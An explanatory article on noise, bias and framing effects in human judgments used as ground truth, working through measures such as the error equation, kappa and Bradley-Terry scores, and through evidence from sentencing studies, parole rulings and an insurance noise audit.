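# Noise and framing effects in human judgments used as ground truth

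## What noise, bias and framing are, and how they are measured

Ground truth is the set of verdicts that people treat as correct when they train or test a person, a rule or a computer model. Sometimes it comes from observation, as when tomorrow's weather shows whether today's forecast was right. For many questions, though, no formula or instrument gives the right answer, so people use human judgment instead. Judgments of the same case differ from person to person and from day to day, and they shift when the case is worded differently. Statisticians, psychologists and doctors have developed ways to measure how much these judgments vary, and AI developers, who face the same problem, now use them too.

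The law may set a maximum prison term, but no calculation produces the right number of years for a particular burglar. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) uses sentencing as its example of an evaluative judgment, because the judge tries to match the punishment to the gravity of the crime and no later event will prove the number right or wrong. A doctor's preference for one treatment over another does involve a prediction, but the doctor never sees how the same patient would have done on the other treatment, so the decision is often measured against what experienced colleagues would have chosen.

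Rating AI answers has the same gap. Software can check a proof or run a program, but a short story has no standard solution, as *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on scoring machine-written fiction, points out. So developers ask people, usually called annotators, to judge. One dataset the paper describes holds 43,827 pairs of texts, and in each pair an annotator has marked the better one.

Perhaps somebody could still write the formula down with enough effort. By 2026 much of the industry was working on a similar assumption, improving its models mainly through written principles, scoring guides and automatic checks. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested how far such methods reach, using 317 million human preference judgments on 2.8 million texts from seven creative domains. It compared predictions from programs, from banks of written criteria, and from models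 trained directly on the judgments. In every domain the trained models captured something that the programs and criteria missed. This doesn't prove that the right criteria don't exist, but at this scale it is decent evidence that a complete formula would not be easy to write down.

Tests whose answers look obvious also rely on human labels. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) discusses one such test, on which people score 90% or less. Since other people supplied the answer key, it is not clear that the test-takers are wrong when their answers differ from it.

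### Scatter, lean and wording

Most of the vocabulary for noise in human judgment comes from the book *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021). They define noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical", and call anyone who gives a verdict a judge, whether or not the person works in a court. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* points to an earlier tradition, lens-model research, which separated error caused by weak clues from error caused by using the clues inconsistently. Dlugos and colleagues searched the medical literature for noise and found 14 relevant studies, none of which discussed the concept directly. Doctors tend to write about inter-rater and intra-rater reliability instead.

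The "should" in the definition means that somebody has to decide that variation is unwanted before anyone measures it. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical; variation becomes noise where an organisation intends its members to give the same judgment.

Bias is error that goes in the same direction on average. Sunstein's example, on a University of Chicago podcast, is a bathroom scale that reads five pounds too heavy every morning. A scale that reads five pounds too heavy one day and five pounds too light the next is noisy but unbiased, and each reading is still wrong. Averaging more readings reduces the noise because the errors cancel, but it does not reduce bias.

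In psychology, "bias" can also mean the mental mechanism that produces a mistake, and Kahneman uses the word both ways. Here it means only the average error. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) explain in *Precision in the Face of Noise* why the two meanings should not be confused. A psychological bias that all judges share shifts their average away from the correct value, while one that differs from judge to judge shows up as noise.

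Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare judgment to target shooting in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*. Someone looking at the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, can see how widely the shots are scattered but not whether they are centred on the bull's-eye. Similarly, anyone with several judgments of the same case can measure noise without knowing the right answer, but can't measure bias that way.

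A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes differently. A surgeon can tell patients that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 out of 100 die. The facts are the same, so if more patients accept the operation after the first description, the wording made the difference. To measure the effect, researchers randomly assign people to one wording or the other and compare their choices. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second choose surgery (invented figures), the framing effect is 20 percentage points. Researchers can measure this without knowing whether surgery is the right choice, because equivalent descriptions should produce the same choices. They can't tell from the difference alone which group chose better.

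Framing can produce either bias or noise. If every surgeon in a hospital talks about survival, the framing shifts all the patients' choices in the same direction, which is bias. If half the surgeons talk about survival and half about death, the same effect makes the choices vary, and an observer who never heard the conversations would record that variation as noise. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, teaching material on training AI from human feedback, lists dependence on framing among the known weaknesses of people's stated preferences, along with their tendency to drift during and after labelling.

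### The error equation

Where a true value does exist, bias and noise add up in a simple way. Suppose a patient turns out to need 10 days in hospital, and two doctors had forecast 9 and 15. Their errors are −1 and +5, which average to +2. That is the bias: on average the forecasts are two days too long. The forecasts themselves average 12, and each lies 3 days from that average, so the noise is 3. (Noise here is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread: the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.) Now square the two errors, 1 and 25, and take the average, which is 13. The same number comes out of the components:

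mean squared error = bias² + noise² = 2² + 3² = 4 + 9 = 13

For any set of verdicts, the mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Each error is the bias plus a remainder, and the remainders average to zero because the bias is the average error. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross term is therefore zero, which leaves the bias squared plus the average squared remainder, or noise squared.

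The equation gives squared bias and squared noise equal weight. Removing the two doctors' shared bias but not their disagreement would reduce the total from 13 to 9. Removing the disagreement instead, so that both said 12, would reduce it to 4. Kahneman suspected that noise is the larger part in many real situations. The book also states that cutting noise does as much good as cutting bias by the same amount. This is true of squared amounts but not of unsquared ones, since reducing noise from 3 to 2 lowers the total by 5, while reducing bias from 2 to 1 lowers it by 3.

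Scattered errors can harm individual patients even when they cancel in the average. Dlugos and colleagues give the example of referrals for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. If some doctors refer too many patients and others too few, the overall rate may look about right, even though some people have a procedure they didn't need and others miss one they needed.

Calculating the bias and the total error requires knowing that the patient really needed 10 days. Without that number, the forecasts of 9 and 15 still show a noise of 3, but the other two can't be calculated. The book says the equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments" (quoted in Hai-Jew, 2023, *Book review*), because error presupposes a true value, and many judgments may not have one. When people decide a prison sentence or rate a short story, only the noise in their judgments can be measured.

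### Three judges, three cases

That view still shows a lot of detail. Here are invented prison terms, in years, from three judges who each read the same three case files.

| | Burglary | Fraud | Robbery | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Judge B | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Judge C | 5 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| Case average | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The noise is the disagreement within each column. The differences along the bottom row are not noise, because most people think robbery should draw longer terms than burglary. The squared distance of a term from its column average, averaged over all nine terms, is 4. The total noise, which the book calls system noise, is the square root of that, 2 years.

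Part of it is level noise, the differences between judges in their average severity. Judge C averages 8 years, while the other two judges average 5 each. The standard deviation of the three averages is about 1.4 years, and its square is 2.

Judges A and B have exactly the same average, so there is no difference in level between them. A defendant would still care a great deal which of the two he got. Judge A gives the burglar more than the fraudster; Judge B gives the fraudster more than three times what the burglar gets. This is pattern noise, differences in how judges respond to particular cases once their averages are allowed for. To calculate it, start from what a judge's average would lead one to expect. Judge A is a year more lenient than the overall average of 6, and burglary averages 4, so the expected term is 3 years. The actual term is 5, which leaves 2 unexplained. Doing this for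 all nine cells, squaring the leftovers and averaging them gives 2 again. The squares add up, in the form that Wahid and colleagues give:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², here 4 = 2 + 2

Not every paper calculates pattern noise this way, so figures from different papers may not be comparable unless their formulas match. The first formula that Kejriwal and colleagues give for "pattern noise" measures the spread of the case averages (the bottom row of the table). If annotators agree perfectly that 60 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, this formula gives 0.49, but a measure of unwanted disagreement should give zero. Kejriwal and colleagues noticed this problem themselves and added a modified version.

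With only one verdict per cell, the table can't show whether Judge A gave the burglar two extra years because of a lasting dislike of burglars or because the case came up at the end of a bad afternoon. Occasion noise is the variation between one judge's verdicts on the same case at different times, and it can be large. Kahneman and colleagues report that when software developers estimated the hours for the same task on two separate days, their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

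Getting each verdict twice helps separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise. If Judge A rereads the burglary file some months later and says 5 again, the extra severity looks like a settled view. If the second answer is 3, the extra severity was probably temporary. Suppose that in a large audit squared pattern noise is 2, as in the table, and the squared gap between a judge's first and second verdicts also averages 2. Occasion noise affects both verdicts, so squared occasion noise is half the average squared gap, or 1. The book counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, so subtracting this 1 from the original 2 leaves 1 for stable pattern noise, which reflects the judge's lasting way of seeing such cases. With only three judges and three cases, chance would make these figures very unreliable.

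It is hard to get a second judgment that is independent of the first. People who recognise a case tend to repeat their earlier answer, to save effort and to stay consistent, and then the occasion noise seems to vanish. Researchers in other fields need repeated judgments just as much. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* describes a method for separating private taste from leftover error in ratings of attractiveness, which works only if each person rates the set of faces twice. The paper also treats a rater's agreement with himself as a kind of ceiling, since there is little reason to expect him to agree with strangers more than that.

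### When the verdict is a label

The spread of numerical judgments, such as prison terms, can be measured by their standard deviation. Many other judgments are labels, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Their consistency can be measured by percentage agreement, the share of cases to which two judges give the same label, but this measure overstates the judges' consistency when one of the labels is rare.

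Suppose two doctors read the same 100 scans, each calls 10 of them positive, and they agree on 90. If they had each marked a tenth of the scans positive at random, they would on average both say "positive" on 1% of scans (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "negative" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% by chance. Their actual agreement is 8 percentage points higher, out of a possible 18.

Cohen's kappa is that fraction:

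kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes kappa as the proportion of agreement left after chance agreement is removed.

With these totals, both doctors must have called the same 5 scans positive, and each must have called another 5 positive alone. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe a measure called positive agreement, which is the number of scans that both doctors call positive divided by the average number that each calls positive. Here it is 5 out of 10, or 50%, so when one doctor calls a scan positive, the other does too only half the time. Almost all of the 90% agreement was on scans that both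 called negative.

Kappa depends on how common each label is, as well as on how often the doctors agree. If they called half the scans positive and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. Cohen's version assumes that each doctor labels scans at random but keeps the same overall rate of positives. Vanbelle and colleagues describe another version, which assumes that each doctor is equally likely to choose either label. For the original scans, it gives 0.80, while Cohen's gives 0.44. Both baselines are hypothetical, so a kappa of 0.8 means little unless the reader knows which version was used and how common each label was.

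A single agreement figure can also hide where the disagreement comes from. Vanbelle and colleagues give a made-up example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. On average, two obstetricians agree on 73% of the recordings. One of the five calls 12 recordings abnormal, while two others call only 6 abnormal. Without the first doctor, agreement rises to 88%. In the book's terms, much of the disagreement was level noise from one severe judge. The estimate is also imprecise because there are only 20 recordings. The kappa for the whole group is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67.

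And kappa, too, is a measure from the back of the target. Two doctors who miss all the same tumours get a perfect score.

### From comparisons to scores

Asking annotators to score an AI answer out of ten can produce level noise, because some people score more generously than others. Asking them which of two answers is better (pairwise comparison) removes most of this noise, since an annotator who scores everything two points too high would still pick the same answer. Pattern noise and occasion noise remain, as do biases such as preferring an answer because of its place in the order (position bias) or because it is longer (length bias).

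Developers train a reward model on such ratings to predict which answers people prefer. It gives each answer a single score, and developers use these scores to train another model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a way for AI to learn from "hard-to-specify signals", meaning judgments that nobody can replace with a formula.

The standard link between the comparisons and the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

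P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b))

where e is the constant 2.718. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training runs this in reverse: it looks for scores that make the recorded winners as likely as possible.

The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that scores of 1 and 0 give a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and so do scores of 101 and 100. A high score therefore means only that people would probably prefer the answer to a lower-scoring answer to the same question. The answer may still be bad, since two terrible answers can have very different scores. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy and warns against reading its output as an absolute measurement.

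The formula also rests on strong assumptions about the people doing the comparing. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it assumes that one number captures everything that makes an answer better or worse, that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that there are no annotator effects, so it makes no difference who did the rating. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

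The same score gap can come from different kinds of noise. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers and 73 choose A. The Bradley–Terry model puts the score gap at 1. All 100 might lean slightly towards A but waver, so that each would choose it about 73 times in 100 on different days. This is occasion noise around a shared opinion. Or 73 might firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, and none of them would ever change their mind. This is stable pattern noise, if it is right to call it noise at all. The developers could only find out which it was by asking the same annotators again.

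## How far sentences and insurance premiums depend on who decides

In his 1973 book *Criminal Sentences*, Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, complained that most defendants in the federal courts had no way to predict their punishment. A defendant might get probation or years in prison. The law set a maximum for each crime and left nearly everything below it to the sentencing judge. Frankel had few numbers, as Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) remarked in *Sentence Decisionmaking*. The mostly anecdotal evidence couldn't show how much sentences depended on the judge, because robbers who received different sentences had usually committed different robberies.

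### Fifty sentencing judges, twenty files

Frankel then helped produce better evidence by chairing the subcommittee that planned an experiment in the Second Circuit, the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The experiment was a noise audit, although nobody called it that, and *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reported the results. Each week for six weeks in the spring of 1974, fifty sentencing judges received five presentence reports, which are probation officers' accounts of the crime and the offender. The first twenty reports came from real cases, ranging from bank robbery to perjury, with names and dates changed.

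The sentencing judges disagreed widely about the same cases. Their sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine in an extortion case, and from 5 to 18 years in a bank robbery case. In both cases at least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six gave 5 years or less, so a few outliers don't explain the spread. In 16 of the 20 cases the judges disagreed on whether the offender should go to prison at all. In 12 cases that disagreement remained after Partridge and Eldridge excluded the five harshest and the five mildest sentences.

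Parole would have narrowed some of these gaps, because prisoners typically served less than their stated terms. The extortion sentences ranged from one year to 6 years and 8 months when measured by earliest parole date. But parole did not help defendants whom one judge sent to prison when another would have given them probation.

To test whether sentences vary because some judges are tougher than others, Partridge and Eldridge ranked the sentences in each of 13 cases, from 1 for the most severe to 50 for the least, and averaged each judge's ranks. Only two judges were consistently severe and only one was consistently lenient. Most of the others had ranks that varied across the whole list from case to case. Judge 33, for example, had an unremarkable average rank of 27, but gave the least severe sentence in one case and the second most severe in another.

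A rough calculation shows that labeling judges "tough" or "soft" would explain little of their disagreement. If the ranks in each case had been assigned at random, the judges' averages over 13 cases would have had a standard deviation of 4, and about 27 of the fifty judges would have averaged within 3 points of the middle rank. In fact, 29 did. Chance doesn't explain the extremes, however, since the harshest judge's average rank of 5.4 was five standard deviations from the middle. So there was some level noise, meaning differences in the judges' average severity, but it is hard to see among most of them.

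The rest must have been pattern noise, occasion noise or a mixture, but nobody can tell which because each judge gave only one sentence per case. Partridge and Eldridge thought each judge might well have a rational and consistent approach that differed from the others', so they were careful not to call the judges erratic.

Other factors did not explain the disagreement any better. The 32 sentencing judges with more than five years on the federal bench disagreed about as much as the 18 newer ones. Judges in Brooklyn's federal district routinely discussed real cases with two colleagues before passing sentence, but years of these meetings had not produced a common approach. Ten extra files came in two versions that differed in a single feature, such as whether the offender had pleaded guilty or was addicted to heroin, and almost none of these features accounted for much of the spread. That last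 result is weaker than it looks because, with about 25 judges reading each version, the statistical test could generally detect only differences of around 40 percentage points or more.

### Sixteen cases across the country

Clancy and colleagues ran a nationwide study in the autumn of 1979. Interviewers spent about ninety minutes with each of 264 federal sentencing judges and asked them to sentence the offenders in 16 invented cases. The analysis of sentences covers 208 of the judges. Each case was a card with seven facts: the offence (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, record and role, whether the offender pleaded guilty or went to trial, the money involved, and either the use of a weapon or membership of a criminal organisation. Most facts were set at extreme values, such as no arrests or twelve arrests and four convictions. The interviewers asked how long the offender should actually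 serve, which removes the effect of parole.

The mean prison term was 84 months. Bank robbers got 66 months more than fraudsters on average, and offenders with long records got 42 months more than those with none. The table below shows how Clancy and colleagues divided up the total variation in prison terms. Its column of independent comparisons is derived from their other figures.

| Source of variation | Share | Sum of squares | Independent comparisons | Mean square |
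|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 45% | 49,735 | 15 | 3,316 |
| Differences between sentencing judges' averages | 21% | 23,916 | 207 | 116 |
| Remainder (interactions) | 34% | 37,985 | 3,105 | 12 |

A mean square is a sum of squares divided by the number of independent comparisons behind it. (The unit is years squared. Only in years do the published effects of the case facts, such as the 66 months between robbery and fraud, roughly reproduce the first row.)

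The first row, like the case averages in the earlier table of three judges, isn't noise. The other two rows are the disagreement, and together they make up more than half of the variation. Clancy and colleagues' arithmetic suggests that the last row contains only disagreement, although they describe it as partly sentencing judges reacting differently to the same facts and partly facts combining in some special way for everybody. The first row has 15 comparisons, one fewer than the number of cases, so it already includes every difference between the case averages, however the facts combine.

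Getting from the table to noise in years takes a few steps. Suppose that all 208 people were equally severe overall. Their averages over 16 cases would still differ a little, because the case-by-case disagreement would not cancel completely, and the second mean square would come out at about 12, the same as the third. It is actually 116. The excess is 104, and it contains each person's general severity 16 times over, once for every case. So:

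level noise² = (116 − 12) / 16 = 6.5, which gives level noise of about 2.5 years

remaining noise² = 12, which gives remaining noise of about 3.5 years

total noise² = 6.5 + 12 = 18.5, which gives total noise of about 4.3 years

If judges' severity follows a bell curve, level noise of 2.5 years means about a third of them would give average sentences below 4.5 or above 9.5 years on the same cards. Level noise accounts for only 35% of the squared noise. The larger part is disagreement about particular cases, which fits what happened in the Second Circuit.

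The remaining 3.5 years can't be divided into pattern noise and occasion noise, because each sentencing judge saw each card only once.

At least some of the remaining 34% of the variation was pattern noise, because sentencing judges differed in how much worse they thought robbery was than fraud. Sixteen cases allow 15 independent contrasts, so if the remainder were random, each contrast would account for about 2.3% of the total variation (34% divided by 15). The contrast between robbery and fraud accounts for 11.7%, five times that share, and the contrast between long and clean records accounts for 4.8%. Lapses of attention could hardly produce this, since they would have to affect the robbery cards but not the fraud cards. The contrasts for the sum at stake, the guilty plea, and the offender's age and role are no larger than random variation alone would produce.

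Clancy and colleagues thought their survey understated the real problem because it did not measure how one judge's sentencing changes over time. This seems only partly right, because although they couldn't measure such changes separately, answers given on a bad day are still in the data, so the total variation already includes some occasion noise.

The survey became famous for the average gap between the sentences of two randomly chosen judges. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021) gives this gap as "more than 3.5 years", and a page on Kahneman's work by the bank UBS puts it at four. On a bell curve, the average gap between two random draws is 1.13 times the standard deviation, so the total standard deviation of 4.3 years in the variance table implies a larger gap, about 4.9 years.

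Some of the difference could come from the shape of the data. Prison terms can't go below zero but can run very high, and some cases probably caused less disagreement than others. Both would pull the average gap below 4.9 years. Alternatively, somebody may have taken the 12 in the last row for the whole of the squared noise, instead of the part left after level noise. The gap would then be 1.13 × 3.5, or 3.9 years, which fits both published figures. Neither account shows its calculation, so this is a guess. Even the lower number is half the average sentence.

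The noise in years also generalizes better to other sets of cases than the percentages do. Clancy and colleagues deliberately chose extreme facts, which spread the case averages far apart and raised the share of variation that came from the cases. With 16 fairly similar robberies, the same disagreement would have made up much more than 55% of the total variation.

The results differed for other punishments. For supervised time (supervision outside prison), the facts of the case explained 1% of the variation, and differences between the judges' averages explained 55%. Some judges used supervision and others didn't. For fines, the figures were 4% and 38%. For the decision whether to imprison at all, differences between the judges' averages explained only 10% of the variation, and interactions explained 53%.

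Clancy and colleagues also examined why some judges were more severe than others. In a subsample of 116 sentencing judges, opinions and region together explained about 40% of the variation in average prison terms. Liberal judges gave shorter terms than conservative ones, and Southern judges gave longer terms than judges elsewhere. Judges who cared more about keeping offenders off the streets also gave longer terms, but disagreement over the aims of punishment may or may not count as error.

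### A court file instead of a card

A judge who reads seven facts on a card and names a sentence has nothing to lose by being careless. Partridge and Eldridge called their own experiment a game, and worried that people weigh a decision less carefully when no defendant will serve the sentence. To look for signs of this, they examined eight cases of kinds that nearly every judge in the circuit handled regularly, and then kept only the experienced sentencing judges. The spread in sentences hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but experienced judges may also answer familiar cases carelessly.

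Later surveys often gave judges less detail. One from 1977, which Econlib quotes from the book *Noise*, asked 47 judges about several cases. For one burglary, their recommended sentences ranged from 30 days and a $100 fine to five years. Andrzej Uhl, a criminologist at Cambridge, calls answers of this sort "cheap talk". A busy person may spend five minutes on a survey, and the researcher then records inattention as disagreement. Short case descriptions could also inflate noise, because each reader fills in the missing details differently.

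Uhl and Pickett (2025) avoided both problems in *Noise in judicial decision-making* by studying an exam that people starting careers as judges take in Poland. Candidates write a full sentencing judgment and justify it at length. They all get the same court file, which is more than 100 pages long, and have 390 minutes. The 232 candidates in the study therefore had plenty of detail, and they had good reason to pay attention because their careers depended on the result. None of them knew what the others were writing. They were also at a similar stage in their careers, so differences in experience could not explain much of the spread.

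The candidates still disagreed about both the type of punishment and the amount. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two randomly chosen candidates would choose different types of punishment about 61% of the time. Prison terms ran from a few months to several years, and some fines were many times larger than others. For one theft, some candidates dropped the proceedings or imposed a fine worth the price of six Big Macs, while others gave four months in prison or 300 hours of community service.

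This is strong evidence that noise in sentencing is not mainly a product of short vignettes and bored respondents. It doesn't show that vignettes measure the amount of noise accurately, because the Polish figures are for one case file under a different country's law, and nobody gave the same candidates a one-page version for comparison.

The exam results may not match real sentencing. The candidates were not yet sitting in court, and a few years among colleagues might teach them what sentences are usual locally, although the Second Circuit results give little reason to expect it. They were also writing for examiners, so they may have chosen safe, conventional sentences, in which case real courts would be noisier. Or they may have concentrated on the legal reasoning and treated the number as secondary. They saw no defendant and heard no arguments from lawyers. Because each candidate sentenced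 a single offender once, nobody can divide the spread into level, pattern and occasion noise.

### Real defendants, assigned at random

Only real cases can show what happens to real defendants, but two courts almost never sentence the same person for the same crime. Researchers can still compare judges if a courthouse assigns cases at random, because each judge should then receive about the same mix of offenders over the years. Suppose one judge's sentences average 30 months and another's average 36 (invented figures). With enough cases, neither chance nor differences between defendants can explain the gap, so it must come from the judges.

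Economists used this method to check whether rules could reduce noise. Frankel's complaint and the Second Circuit experiment had won over Senator Edward Kennedy, and in 1984, after a decade of work, Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act, which set up a commission to write guidelines. These took effect in 1987. They give each crime a severity score and each offender a criminal history score, and a table lists a narrow range of months for each combination. Judges normally had to choose a sentence within that range.

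*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared federal caseloads before and after the sentencing guidelines. The expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences fell from about 17% in 1986–87 to about 11% in 1988–93. In months the fall looks smaller, from 4.9 to 3.9, as HumbleDollar reports, because the average sentence got longer. Dividing the months by the percentages gives an average of about 29 months before the guidelines and 35 months after.

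These gaps are far smaller than those in Clancy's 1981 survey, where level noise of 2.5 years implies an average gap of about 2.9 years between two judges' average sentences. That is 41% of the mean sentence, against 17% in the courts a few years later. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein wrote that noise in real courtrooms is "surely only worse" than in the survey, because real cases are more complex, but level noise appears to be lower in the courts. Plea agreements, probation officers' recommendations and known local habits may all pull real sentences together, and most real caseloads contain fewer extreme cases than the survey did. The court figure also leaves out differences between regions, because cases are randomly assigned only within a courthouse.

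In January 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the federal sentencing guidelines could only be advisory. Judges still had to calculate the guideline range, but they could depart from it much more freely. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them and found that the differences between judges had doubled since the ruling. The US Sentencing Commission followed 30 cities up to 2017 and reported in 2019 that in most of them the length of a sentence depended increasingly on which judge got the case.

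The gap between judges narrowed under the guidelines and widened again when they were loosened, which is better evidence of the guidelines' effect than either change alone. New drug laws or new appointments might have narrowed the gap in the late 1980s, but it would be quite a coincidence if something else had also widened it just when the rules loosened.

A guideline table with two scores gives the same range to offenders who differ in ways the scores leave out. If that range is too harsh, the guidelines reduce noise but leave the bias, because all judges will be too harsh. Some discretion can also move to prosecutors, who choose the charge and therefore the row of the table. Many people in the law objected that guidelines would destroy the careful weighing of each individual. Clancy and colleagues had answered this objection before the guidelines existed, arguing that sentencing judges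 already worked from guidelines of their own making and that the problem was that no two sets matched.

### What averages leave out

All the courtroom figures above compare averages, so they measure only level noise. Such a comparison would show no difference between Judges A and B in the earlier invented table, because both have an average sentence of 5 years.

The 1981 survey gives some idea of how much a comparison of averages can miss. Such a comparison would have picked up 6.5 of the survey's 18.5 in squared noise. If courts resembled the survey in this respect, the fall from 17% to 11% would describe about a third of the problem. Whether the rest changed is unknown. The guidelines probably also reduced pattern noise, although the averages can't confirm this. They fix the weight of the offence and the criminal record, the two facts on which sentencing judges differed most in the survey.

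In some courts, several people vote on the same defendant. Henrik Sigstad studied more than 2,900 such cases from five settings, including the US Supreme Court, the Norwegian Court of Appeals and an appeal court in São Paulo, according to a summary by BI Norwegian Business School (2026). Economists often estimate effects such as what prison does to people's later lives by comparing defendants assigned by chance to a strict judge with those assigned to a lenient one. The usual method assumes that a judge who is stricter on average is at least as strict in every case. Pattern noise violates that assumption, because a judge who is more lenient on average may be the harsher one towards a particular defendant.

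Sigstad used the votes to examine how much such reversals would distort the economists' estimates, and concluded that they could keep using random assignment. That is little evidence of fairness to individuals, because reversals can roughly balance out across thousands of cases and still decide what happens in each one. Votes are also a coarser measure than sentences, since two judges who both vote to convict look identical even if one would give two years and the other ten.

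### Before and after lunch

Kahneman and colleagues also count the sentencing judge's mood, fatigue and even the weather as sources of noise. The study people usually cite for this, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), is about parole. It examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards, whose eight judges took two food breaks a day. The share of rulings in prisoners' favour was about 65% at the start of each session, fell towards zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after the break. Kahneman edited the paper for the journal that published it. In a 2018 interview, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), he still gave lunch as an example of what sways judges.

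If hunger or tiredness caused the fall, the occasion noise would be very large. A direct test would put the same prisoner before the same judge at ten o'clock and again at noon. The Israeli data have different prisoners at different times, so they can replace that test only if the order of the cases is unrelated to their merits.

After asking people who worked in the system, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011) that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each prison's group. These prisoners win parole less often at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation.

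Another objection concerns how judges plan their time and doesn't rely on differences between the prisoners. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, compared with five for refusals. A judge with a few minutes left before lunch may sensibly put off a case that looks long, and long cases succeed more often, so the last places before the break go mostly to quick refusals. Glöckner (2016) simulated this in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* and found that ordinary planning could produce much of the fall in favourable rulings, even if hunger affected no decision.

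The size of the effect should also have raised doubts. If hunger could cut a prisoner's chances from two in three to almost none, people would notice similar effects in every office and hospital before lunch. In *The Myth of the Hungry Judge*, a lawyer's summary of the criticism, Nogacki allows that smaller influences of this type may exist, which seems the fairest reading. Occasion noise in court may be real, but these rulings are poor evidence of its size. The sentencing experiments can't provide a better estimate because each person gave only one verdict on each case.

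### What two underwriters charge

An insurance underwriter decides what to charge for taking on a risk. For a car, a formula mostly determines the price. For something like a financial firm's cover against fraud, the company relies on a specialist's judgment, so the premium depends on which specialist is free that day.

In 2015 Kahneman and colleagues ran a noise audit at a large insurance company. The firm's own staff wrote up realistic cases, and 48 underwriters set premiums for them, as they would in their normal work. To compare two underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. An example that Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* repeats has one underwriter charging $9,500 and another $16,700:

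difference = 16,700 − 9,500 = 7,200

average = (16,700 + 9,500) / 2 = 13,100

7,200 / 13,100 = 0.55, or 55%

These premiums show the typical disagreement between two underwriters, although Insurance Thought Leadership presents them as a case of unusually wide disagreement. The median difference across pairs of underwriters was 55%, so half of the pairs differed by more. The company's executives had expected about 10%, which around the same average would mean premiums of $12,445 and $13,755. Kahneman and colleagues later asked 828 senior executives from various industries the same question, and their median answer was also 10%.

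How large the gap sounds depends on the denominator. If two premiums differ by 55% of their average, the difference is 76% of the lower premium and 43% of the higher one. All three figures are correct, but a reader who takes 55% to mean "55% more expensive" will underestimate the disagreement.

For the company the errors don't cancel, because it loses money whether a premium is too high or too low. If the right premium is about $13,100, the underwriter who asks for $16,700 may lose the customer to a competitor, and the one who asks for $9,500 wins a customer whose premium doesn't cover the expected claims.

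The audit doesn't establish Kahneman's claim in the 2018 interview that the underwriters were "absolutely wasting their time" as far as assessing risk was concerned. If premiums for different customers range from $5,000 to $500,000, two underwriters can be 55% apart on every case and still agree very well about which customers are risky. To judge whether their work has any value, one would need to know how much the premiums differed from case to case, which the first row of the 1981 table shows for prison terms.

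Kahneman and colleagues have not named the company or published the case files and individual premiums, so nobody else can divide the 55% into level noise and pattern noise or calculate its margin of error. The summary figures also differ between accounts. The interview gives 50 people and a difference of 50%, while the 2021 account gives 48 people and 55%. For the employees who estimate the cost of claims, Kahneman said 58%, while strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives 43%. An earlier article by Kahneman and others in the *Harvard Business Review* (2016), which Collins summarises, reports an average of 48% for one financial firm, with individual tasks between 34% and 62%, and a range of 46% to 70% for another firm. Different tasks, different ways of averaging, or rounding in conversation may explain some of these differences. All the figures are several times what the executives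 expected, so the main point holds, but the exact 55% deserves less weight than it usually gets.

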